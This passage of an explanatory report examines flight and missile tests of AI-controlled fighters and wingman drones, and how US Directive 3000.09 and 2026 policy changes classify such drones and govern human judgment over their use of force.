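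The number 27 is hard to interpret, though, because Ryan doesn't say how many attempts there were or whether the T-38 tried to escape. The testers had chosen the target, and nobody reported even a simulated shot. HAVE HEAT is good evidence that software can track a target with a live sensor and use that track to manoeuvre into position.

A second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, ran at the same time. Engineers loaded an AI agent from an outside supplier into the X-62A's mission computer and tested safety rules intended to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. If such rules work independently of the agent, an air force can change suppliers and keep the same protection. Ryan reports that the ground tests for both programmes took less than three months, but does not say how often the rules took effect or whether they ever failed.

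### VENOM and AIR

There is only one X-62A, and it differs greatly from the F-16s in ordinary squadrons. So the Air Force and DARPA have converted standard F-16s to carry AI software, under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model; "Viper" is a nickname for the F-16). In July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent was controlling one of them in flight over Florida.

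An add-on kit connects the agent to the aircraft's flight controls and sensors without changing the F-16's core software. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can move between human and AI control with one switch. DARPA calls this "human-on-the-loop" testing. Unlike the supervisor of an uncrewed wingman drone, this pilot can look out of the window, feel an odd manoeuvre as it begins, and take over without a radio.

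The July announcement describes autonomous flight control but mentions no opponent or attack, real or simulated. VENOM's main value so far is that several ordinary fighters can now be used as test aircraft, so DARPA can test more agents and eventually fly more than one AI-controlled aircraft at a time.

DARPA plans to use them for its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is meant to produce software for BVR combat between groups of aircraft. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who manages AIR, said the "planned evolution" is from single-aircraft to multi-aircraft flights. The lessons should inform the CCA programme.

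AIR also aims to make simulations quicker to build and better at predicting what happens in the air. AI agents learn their tactics in simulators. If a simulator gives a missile too much range, an agent may learn to fire too early, and the mistake won't show up until the agent flies against a real opponent.

Brigadier General James Valpiani, then a DARPA programme manager, saw great potential for AI to help people handle the complexity of BVR combat. But he also said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in the confusion of war. His caution is notable in a press release about a success, and it is reasonable because DARPA has not yet reported a multi-aircraft BVR fight with AI agents flying real aircraft.

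### Drones that take orders from a cockpit

Other tests have focused on the radio link between pilot and drone. In July 2025 the US Air Force announced that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries in an air combat training scenario in Florida. The Valkyrie, a jet drone made by Kratos, stood in for the CCAs, which had not yet flown. The Air Force described the Valkyries as semi-autonomous but did not disclose what the pilots ordered them to do, who chose the targets or how the mock fight ended, and it reported no weapon release.

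NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a test on 11 December 2025 in which Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two BQM-177As over a sea range in California. The BQM-177A is a small jet drone that the Navy normally uses for target practice, so it is a cheap way to test software. The F/A-18 that led the drones and the two enemy aircraft they faced existed only in a simulation connected to the drones.

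The virtual F/A-18 ordered the drones to defend set patrol areas. When the simulated enemies tried to enter, the drones "responded according to their mission tasking". This order is closer to the named-area arrangement than to an order to attack a particular aircraft, and it would leave the software some choice about which intruder to confront. NAVAIR does not say whether the response included simulated shots or whether the drones needed permission first.

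One official quoted in the announcement said this was the first time the team had flown a "fully autonomous aircraft" on a mission beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator. Here, "beyond visual range" refers to the distance between the operator and the drone, not the distance to an enemy. An earlier flight in August had tested only basic control and simple autonomous behaviour. The whole effort took 16 months.

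The F-22 has also flown with the MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics drone that the company had used for more than five years as a substitute for a CCA. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet computer to control an MQ-20 over Nevada in a flight funded by General Atomics, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. The two aircraft flew together again in California in February 2026, this time with a newer control interface and government-owned autonomy software.

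General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* lists the orders that the F-22 pilot gave the MQ-20 drone in February. The pilot changed the drone's route and told it to fly tactical manoeuvres, go on combat air patrol (circling in an assigned area to guard it) and engage airborne threats. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that these engagements were simulated.

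David Alexander, who heads General Atomics' aircraft division, said the test had shown that the software could use the drone's sensors "to make independent decisions". He did not say which decisions. He could have meant turning to keep a target in view or choosing which target to attack, which carry very different risks. If the test included simulated shots, the company did not disclose who authorised them.

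The October 2026 flight that ExecutiveGov describes repeated this arrangement with a single YFQ-44A, one of the types the Air Force is buying. Airforce Technology says the purpose is to let the drone act autonomously while the fighter's crew stays responsible for higher-level tactical decisions.

The Air Force did not name the autonomy software, which makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. It also did not disclose who decided on the simulated attacks. The flight involved one pilot and one drone, so it offered little evidence about the workload of supervising several drones.

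### Missile shots at real targets

Türkiye and Australia were the first to fire missiles from such drones at physical targets, both in late 2025. A Turkish Kızılelma launched two Gökdoğan radar-guided missiles, one of them at a target drone, according to Trevithick (2026) in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. Baykar, the manufacturer, said the Kızılelma found and tracked the jet-powered target with its own radar and hit it with the missile.

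If Baykar's account is accurate, the Kızılelma did more of its own sensing than the drones in the other missile shots, because it did not depend on another aircraft to find its target. Baykar has not disclosed who authorised the launch or how much of the engagement the onboard software controlled. A person on the ground could have made every decision with the same result.

In December 2025 the Royal Australian Air Force and Boeing fired an AIM-120 from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat and destroyed a Phoenix, an Australian-made jet target. According to Boeing, an F/A-18F carrying a pilot and a weapons officer flew in formation with the drone and tracked the target with its sensors. The F/A-18F shared the track with the drone and with an E-7A Wedgetail, a large surveillance aircraft with a powerful radar. An operator aboard the E-7A supervised the drone and authorised the shot. The drone, which had adjusted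 its position for the attack, then fired.

This is the most complete example so far of how such a team is supposed to work. It also shows that the person with release authority does not have to be the pilot flying alongside. The F/A-18F provided a good view of the target, while the E-7A operator had a wider radar picture and, with no fighter to fly, could concentrate on the drone. Crewed aircraft found the target, people decided to attack it, and the drone carried the missile, manoeuvred and launched it.

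Both tests took place under controlled conditions against an expected target. A real enemy might have fired back, jammed the radar or turned away in time. But the missiles had to find and hit a moving jet, which the American tests did not require.

### The American shots

The Air Force prepared for its first missile shot in stages. According to DVIDS, a YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles so the test team could see how they affected its handling. The team then checked the data link between the aircraft and the missile in simulation, to ensure the drone carried out an operator's commands exactly. The drone then fired an AIM-120 over California's Mojave Desert in a test that the Air Force announced on 15 July 2026.

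Press reports called this a "live-fire" test, though an Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert (Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026)). "Inert" presumably means that the missile had no explosive warhead, since its rocket motor plainly worked. The target was digital, so there was nothing for a warhead to destroy.

General Wilsbach told Breaking Defense (2026) that the missile left the aircraft and "was tracking the target", but he declined to give more details. Since there was no target aircraft, the missile's own radar had nothing to home on. The missile most likely steered towards a simulated track that the drone or another system sent it. That would have tested the guidance used for most of the flight, but not the final homing.

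Anduril claimed more for the test than the Air Force did. In a statement quoted by Trevithick, Mark Shushnar, the company's vice president for autonomous airpower, said it was "more than a simple weapons release test" and described an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike". Beyond line of sight usually means that the curve of the Earth or an obstacle blocks a radio signal's direct path, so a satellite or another aircraft has to relay the signal. Shushnar did not explain whether he meant the path to the operator or to the target. If he meant the operator, the test also included a relayed command link.

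His list of events starts from a finished target track and leaves out how that track was produced, so it covers less than "end-to-end" suggests. New Atlas reports that the operator who authorised the shot was on the ground, so this was not a test of a fighter pilot commanding an armed drone.

General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November 2026, over the Navy's China Lake range in California. D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that the missile was an AIM-120 and the target was again digital. The preparation was also similar. Rogoway quotes an Air Force statement that flights with inert missiles had checked the data link and whether the drone followed operator commands.

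The internal bay was new. Unlike a missile under a wing, which is already in the open air, a missile in a bay has to leave through an open door and get clear of the aircraft before it can safely fly away. The disturbed air around the opening can push it in unexpected directions. In General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), Alexander called the shot "complex" and said that carrying missiles internally improves stealth and aerodynamics and helps protect the aircraft's structure.

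Those are good reasons to want a weapons bay, but they have little to do with autonomy. The company's announcement does not identify who ordered the shot, where the target track came from or which mission software was running. The Air Force has made a general promise that a human operator decides every weapon release, and that should have applied here. Apart from that, less is publicly known about the decisions behind this shot than about those behind Anduril's.

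A digital target is a sensible choice for a first shot because testers can place it anywhere, repeat the same approach exactly and fire without endangering another aircraft. General White said that Anduril's test let the team compare its digital models with actual data, which is necessary before anyone can rely on simulated shots. But success in such a test means only that the missile left the aircraft cleanly and flew where it should, while the Turkish and Australian drones also had to contribute to an actual hit. Five missiles in four tests are far too few to show how often an engagement would succeed.

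### Emerald Flag

All of these tests used few aircraft, and the testers knew roughly what would happen. Exercise Emerald Flag, in Florida, should be harder. In *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported on 3 December that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had just arrived for it. The Air Force had published no results by then.

The drones flew there from Nevada, about 1,785 miles (2,870 kilometres, or 1,550 nautical miles). Trevithick and Altman note that neither type can refuel in the air, so the journey gives some idea of their range. If they flew nonstop, the distance is consistent with the Air Force's claim of a combat radius above 700 nautical miles, although an aircraft uses fuel faster in combat than on a steady cross-country flight.

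The Air Force has run Emerald Flag since 2020, mainly to test the networks that connect aircraft, sensors and command posts. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, described the plan for the drones in September. His unit, a squadron-sized group in Nevada, is working out how to use CCAs. The drones would join older and newer crewed fighters in an attack on enemy air power, and the team would demonstrate the "end-to-end chain" live for the first time.

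"Live" here may mean that real aircraft pass a real track from one to another, a person orders an attack, and the drone simulates a launch instead of firing a missile. Bartlett said the drones' part would be small. He hoped that pilots would begin to trust them, and he wanted to answer basic technical questions, such as whether the radio works and whether the button he pushes "to say 'target'" works.

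That button suggests that a person will designate the target, at least in this exercise. His questions also show that the work is still at an early stage. The Air Force has ordered production aircraft, but the unit that will teach squadrons to use them is still checking that a pilot's order reaches the drone correctly.

Australia's MQ-28 has a little more experience with large exercises. It took part in Valiant Shield 26 in the Pacific earlier in 2026, with help from Bartlett's unit. Trevithick and Altman note that it is not officially part of the American CCA programme, and they do not describe it taking part in a simulated or real missile engagement during the exercise.

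### Which steps each test covered

The table shows who or what handled the main steps in each test. It leaves out the hostile declaration because no published account describes software making that decision. "Set beforehand" means the testers had already chosen the opponent.

| Test | Opponent | Tracking | Target selection | Manoeuvring | Authority to fire, and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Exact position from the simulator | Set beforehand | AI, in simulation | AI fired a simulated gun |
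| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Information from outside the aircraft | Set beforehand | AI | No weapon fired |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Crewed Gripen D on one flight | Gripen E's sensors | Set beforehand | AI | Pilot, advised by AI; no missile fired |
| Four XQ-58As, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Drones, under two pilots' orders | Not disclosed; no weapon release reported |
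| Kızılelma, 2025 | Jet target | Drone's own radar, according to Baykar | Set beforehand | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; missile hit |
| MQ-28, 2025 | Jet target | Crewed F/A-18F | Set beforehand | Drone | Operator in an E-7A; missile hit |
| Two BQM-177As, 2025 | Two simulated aircraft | Simulation | Drones had areas to defend; further choice not disclosed | Drones | Not disclosed; no shot reported |
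| F-22 and MQ-20, February 2026 | Simulated | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Drone, under the pilot's orders | Not disclosed; simulated engagement |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Crewed T-38 | Infrared pod | Set beforehand | AI | No weapon fired |
| VENOM F-16, announced July 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | AI | No weapon fired |
| YFQ-44A shot, announced July 2026 | Digital | Software received a track | Operator ordered the attack | Drone | Operator; inert missile launched |
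| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Simulated | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Drone, under the pilot's orders | Not disclosed; simulated combat tasks |
| YFQ-42A shot, November 2026 | Digital | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Individual not disclosed, but policy requires a human; missile launched |

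## When does US policy count such a drone as an autonomous weapon?

US policy counts a drone as an autonomous weapon if, once activated, it can choose targets and attack them without further input from an operator. A drone that flies itself into position and decides when to fire is still "semi-autonomous" if a person picked the target, however sophisticated its software. If the drone picks the target, senior Pentagon officials normally have to approve the system before full development and again before squadrons can use it.

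The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, sets these rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It first issued the directive in 2012 and last published a revision in January 2023. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, but no new text was public by early December, so this section uses the 2023 version.

### The directive does not require a human to approve every shot

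The directive's central requirement is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People, including some officers who work with these weapons, often take this to mean that a human must approve each attack.

*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Gregory Allen's 2022 commentary for CSIS, a Washington research institute, gives two examples of the confusion. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for counter-drone weapons, said that existing policy required a human to authorise engagements. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim about lethal attacks on people. Allen wrote that neither the directive nor any other department policy contained such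 a rule.

Allen was writing about the 2012 text, but the 2023 revision did not add the rule either. So Lieutenant Colonel Borger's 2026 statement that a Pentagon directive requires humans to stay in control of lethal decisions is at best a loose summary. The Air Force's promise that a human operator will decide every weapon release from its drones is stricter than the directive. The Air Force made that promise itself, so it could presumably withdraw it without any change to Directive 3000.09.

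Human judgment can come well before the shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon, only that people be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander might study the air traffic over a stretch of ocean, consider how the drone performed in tests, and then send it to attack any enemy bomber it finds there in the next ten minutes. That commander has exercised judgment, but the directive sets no measure for whether the level of judgment was appropriate.

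The US government deliberately left the standard vague. In a 2018 white paper it called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A crew defending a ship against a dozen incoming missiles has no time to approve each shot, whereas a crew planning to bomb a building usually has time to check. This flexibility means that an outsider can hardly ever show that a weapon fails the standard. Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds it just as ambiguous.

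Other requirements are more concrete, and they apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department must test the weapon rigorously in realistic conditions. If an order to a drone stayed valid indefinitely, wherever the target went, it would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

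### Who selects the target

Under the directive's glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2012 version had "human operator" in both definitions. The 2023 version dropped "human" but defines an operator as a person, so software cannot fill the role.

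An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets a person step in and stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Such a system, often described as having a "human on the loop", is still an autonomous weapon under US policy because it can select and engage targets if the person does nothing. A pilot's power to veto a drone's choice therefore doesn't make the drone semi-autonomous.

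Software in a semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and guide the missile to its target. The operator only has to keep control of the decision to select targets. For example, a drone is still semi-autonomous if its pilot names an aircraft as the target and the drone waits to fire until the estimated chance of a hit passes 70%, even though no human chose the moment of launch.

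The same definition covers missiles that find their target after launch, such as the AIM-120, if operators use tactics that maximize the chance that only selected targets are in the airspace the missile searches when its own radar turns on. The directive therefore accepts some risk that the missile will find the wrong aircraft, even when a pilot personally ordered the shot, provided crews work to keep that risk low.

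US policy defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what its makers intend it to do, so a drone can seem to fit both definitions. Just Security gives Anduril's Altius drones as an example. They look autonomous because the company has marketed them as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. But they also look semi-autonomous, because Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack.

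A wingman drone could easily be in the same position, because software that can rank approved targets can probably rank unapproved ones too. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior review of any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. An Air Force drone with an emergency-only setting to "attack anything hostile in this area" would therefore normally need approval, even if pilots never used the setting. The policy is less clear about a drone with software that could select targets but no mode intended for doing so. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended modes, so the most likely reading is that such a drone does not need senior review, though a reviewer who gave more weight to the word "can" might disagree.

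It can also be unclear which machine the definitions apply to. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should itself count as a weapon system, because it may select the target. In a mixed formation, a fighter's computer could choose a target and order the drone to attack it without any person involved. The drone would not qualify as semi-autonomous, because no operator had selected the target. But an official who examined only the drone would see just that it had followed an order.

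### Four orders a pilot might give

The table applies the 2023 definitions to four orders. The first three categories follow closely from the glossary, but the last involves more interpretation.

| Order | Who selects the target | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Attack this aircraft" | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| "Attack that flight of four" | Pilot selects the group; drone chooses within it | Semi-autonomous | No |
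| "Attack any aircraft of this type in this area" | Drone | Autonomous | Yes |
| "Defend me against incoming missiles" | Drone | Autonomous, operator-supervised if someone can stop it | Probably not, if someone can stop it |

In the simplest case, the pilot orders the drone to attack a specific aircraft. The drone may then choose its path and when to launch a missile, and the pilot doesn't have to approve the launch separately.

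A drone ordered to "attack that flight of four" also remains semi-autonomous, because the glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete group "such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft". The drone may choose which of the four to shoot at first and fire both its missiles without further approval. Under the directive, one human decision can cover several shots and possibly several deaths.

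The directive becomes harder to apply when the targeted flight of fighters breaks up. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. Fighters scatter much faster. Two pairs that turn in opposite directions at 300 metres per second each are 18 kilometres apart after 30 seconds, and other aircraft may be flying between them.

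A sensible reading is that the pilot selected four particular aircraft, and each stays selected while the drone tracks it without a break. If the drone loses one and then detects a similar aircraft nearby, treating it as the same aircraft comes close to selecting a new target, and the drone should refer the decision to the pilot. The glossary does not mention unbroken tracks, so this too is interpretation, but it fits the rule that a weapon must stop or seek further input when it cannot complete an attack as the operator intended.

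A drone that can carry out the order "Attack any aircraft of this type in this area" counts as an autonomous weapon. The glossary states that a type of target, such as a particular model of aircraft, is not a specific target group. The pilot describes what to attack, and the drone decides which aircraft match. Making the area smaller or the time shorter lowers the risk, but the drone still counts as autonomous. The policy doesn't forbid such an order, but a drone built to accept it needs senior approval.

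The last two orders could look almost the same on a touchscreen. A pilot who draws a box around four symbols might be selecting those four aircraft, or might be telling the drone to select whatever flies into the box during the next two minutes. Designers would have to make the meaning obvious, since the directive requires controls that show what the operator does and what the system does.

A pilot who tells a drone to "defend me against incoming missiles" leaves it to select the targets, because nobody can list the missiles in advance. A missile that averages 1,000 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 20 seconds, so a person has little time to approve anything. The directive therefore exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a platform with people on board against urgent or overwhelming attacks. It includes "networked"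 defence, where the weapon is not on the platform it protects, so it seems to cover a drone that shoots down a missile heading for a crewed fighter.

How much further the exemption goes is debatable. It covers only local defence against "materiel" targets, a term that ordinarily means equipment. A missile clearly qualifies. The enemy fighter that launched it is also equipment, but it has a pilot inside and may already have turned for home, leaving no attack to intercept. The better reading is that the drone may shoot down the missile but needs a pilot's order to attack the fighter.

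A separate exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. It also requires materiel targets, but it is looser because it mentions neither local defence nor urgent attacks. On the broadest reading, it could let a drone attack whatever threatened it, even at long range. Since the enemy will often be shooting at a wingman drone, almost every engagement could then count as self-defence. This reading is aggressive, but the text does not clearly rule it out.

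Both defensive exemptions require that an operator can stop the attack, which normally means a working data link. They waive only the senior review, so the drone would still have to meet the directive's other requirements, including those on human judgment, testing and legal review. None of the published flight tests of these drones involved shooting down an incoming missile, so this order is mostly hypothetical for now.

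### The two senior reviews and the waiver

Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before it goes into use, they review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group with lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises them.

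The Department of Defense lists seven things officials must check at each stage. Before development, they check, among other things, whether the design allows appropriate human judgment, whether the weapon will stay within the time and area its operators intend, and whether its method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. Before use, they look for evidence that the weapon, its controls and its operators' training work in realistic conditions. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that lawyers have completed a review.

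"Formal development" starts at a set point in the Pentagon's buying process, generally after a preliminary design review. The Air Force has ordered production CCAs, so the drones have presumably passed that point. If the service planned from the start to give them an autonomous mode outside the exemptions, the first senior review should have happened by now. If it had no such plan, officials should have recorded why the drones are exempt, because the directive calls for that record before development and again before use. No exemption record or senior-review approval for the CCAs is public, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has been largely unwilling to discuss which weapons have gone through review.

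The second review must come before "fielding", which means making a weapon available for real operations. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so the two American missile shots and Exercise Emerald Flag do not show whether the drones have this approval or need it.

A software update could turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous weapon under the policy. If an update to its mission software added a mode for choosing targets by type, the drone would need both reviews unless one of the defensive exemptions applied. A drone already approved as an autonomous weapon would need new reviews only if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings changed enough to take it outside the original approval. The directive does not define how much change is enough.

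The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". This could matter early in a war, when commanders might want drones to keep fighting through heavy jamming. Congress has passed laws that require the department to keep it informed, though they don't give it a vote on individual weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must tell Congress whenever it issues a waiver, notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and send them a yearly report until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

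Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed any autonomous weapon for attack, but also no direct statement from the Defense Department that it hasn't. In 2022 Allen wrote that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the senior review.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a set of orders on using AI in defence and intelligence. It gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review of the directive every year. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

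That reading fits most of the text, which blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But the memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and keeps commanders responsible for how they use it. It does not direct Hegseth to drop the human-judgment standard or shorten the senior reviews. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This describes supervision more than prior approval, so a drone that chose its own targets while a pilot supervised could meet the definition.

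The Pentagon could have revised the directive without publishing the change. The law requires Hegseth to notify the defence committees of a change but not to announce it publicly, and the Pentagon kept another important revision quiet in 2026. Even so, a claim that a new directive is in force is weak evidence unless it comes with the text.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg report, revealed in June that the Pentagon had approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. This doctrine guides how American forces decide what to attack. The revised document is unpublished, though not classified. A new chapter on the future foresees a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may require "completely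 autonomous systems".

The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for ethical guidelines, which are to be written later. Nothing in the report suggests that the doctrine changes the directive's definitions or cancels the senior reviews, so a wingman drone that selects its own targets would still need approval. But the doctrine does indicate where military planners think air combat may go. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may accurately describe practice in June 2026, but the directive does not guarantee that it will stay true.

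### Congress and the planned command

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, how the department would stop enemies from manipulating the weapons, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June.

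He also worried that if an American weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, that country might restrict American use of its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident on purpose. This argument applies strongly to wingman drones, because they would probably need allied airfields in a war with China, and tricking a drone into shooting at an allied jet could do more political damage than shooting down the drone.

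Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would put more of the policy into law, namely the human-judgment standard and the review process. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

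The committee's draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the Republican majority accepted language that came largely from two Democrats. The provisions Liang describes do not require a human to approve every shot. The record-keeping rule might make the most difference to a wingman drone, because investigators could check afterwards whether a false track, a bad identification or the pilot's order had sent a missile to the wrong aircraft.

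A House committee approved a shorter version on 5 June that would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues but leave it more discretion. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate language would become law, and in October the two chambers had still not settled the final bill. The Senate committee's provisions have no legal force unless the final law includes them. The Pentagon can still rewrite its own directive, although it must notify Congress. Other countries are unlikely to constrain the Pentagon soon. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva agreed in November to two more years of talks instead of binding rules.

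On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. In *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, Peniston (2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that each cover a region or a type of operation. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October.

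Accounts differ on whether Congress has to approve a new combatant command. Vincent reports that Congress must authorise it in law. The National Law Review reports that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The accounts are partly compatible, because without those powers the command would be much weaker than the one Hegseth described. The Senate committee's draft includes a similar command with more limited buying powers.

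The plan does not by itself change who approves an autonomous weapon. Under the current directive, a combatant commander may use such weapons only in the ways that officials have approved. But a four-star officer responsible for fielding autonomous systems quickly would be an influential advocate for faster approval. The command's authority over CCAs is unclear, since its stated mission emphasises cheap drones that the military can build in large numbers.

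### Should approval be faster?

Hegseth argues for speed because "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The memorandum adds that rivals are deploying autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. If a Chinese drone can fire without a pilot's approval and an American one cannot, the American drone may lose the fight in the seconds it spends waiting. Faster adoption might also reduce civilian harm. A 2018 US government paper claimed that automated identification and targeting could let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less harm to civilians.

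Slow reviews are a particular problem for software, because developers may need to retrain a machine-learning system whenever the enemy changes its tactics. In 2022 Allen warned that requiring a full senior review after each retraining could make a "formidable" barrier insurmountable. He suggested that officials approve the process for making and testing updates, and list in advance the new features that would need another review. The 2023 revision went partway by requiring new reviews only for substantial changes. His suggestion is still a good one for wingman drones, because a team that finds a dangerous error in the targeting software should be able to fix it quickly.

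ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026) describes instructions Hegseth signed in September to speed up approval of systems that defend against drones. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. The memo does not cover wingman drones. Shooting down a small drone near a base is usually simpler than choosing among distant aircraft, some of which may carry friendly crews or passengers, so a 10-day limit could be reckless for wingman drones even if it works for counter-drone systems.

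One argument against faster reviews is that good evidence takes time to collect. Liang notes that the Pentagon asked Congress to cut its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds in the same year that the Senate committee proposed giving the office more work on autonomous weapons. Faster decisions with fewer testers would mean approving weapons on less evidence. A flaw in target-selection software could also affect every drone that runs it, not just the one aircraft endangered when a pilot misjudges a track.

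The benefit of a faster senior review may also be smaller than its supporters suggest. Drones that attack only the aircraft or flights their pilots select do not need that review, and this is roughly how the Air Force says it will use its CCAs. Some of the past delay may have come from misunderstanding. Pelini, whose office developed defences against drones, believed that policy forbade a kind of autonomy that the directive allowed and, according to Allen, exempted from senior review, so clearer guidance would have helped him more than a shorter review.

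Deadlines for reviewers and a quicker route for routine software fixes would speed up the process without lowering its standards. A change to the directive's glossary could matter much more. If "specific target group" were redefined to include every aircraft of one type in a defined area, a drone ordered to attack them would count as semi-autonomous. The Air Force could then give its drones that order without senior review, even if the sentence about appropriate human judgment did not change.

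## How would identification and rules of engagement work when software proposes the target?

Software on a wingman drone could gather evidence about an unknown aircraft, suggest a label such as "hostile", and check the parts of the rules of engagement that depend on measurement. A person would then judge whether the evidence is good enough and what the other aircraft's crew intends. US officials describe their plans in roughly this way. The arrangement depends on the labels usually being right, but in busy airspace even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the aircraft it labels "hostile".

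### What each kind of evidence can prove

The first check is usually identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded query that friendly transponders answer. A former US fighter pilot quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said that pilots normally send this query first and, if no friendly code comes back, go and look at the aircraft.

A correct IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the current encryption keys to fake it. A missing reply can't confirm an enemy, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to an old code, or the aircraft may be an airliner with no military transponder. The same pilot said that a missing transponder signal is "not a basis to engage" an aircraft that shows no hostile intent.

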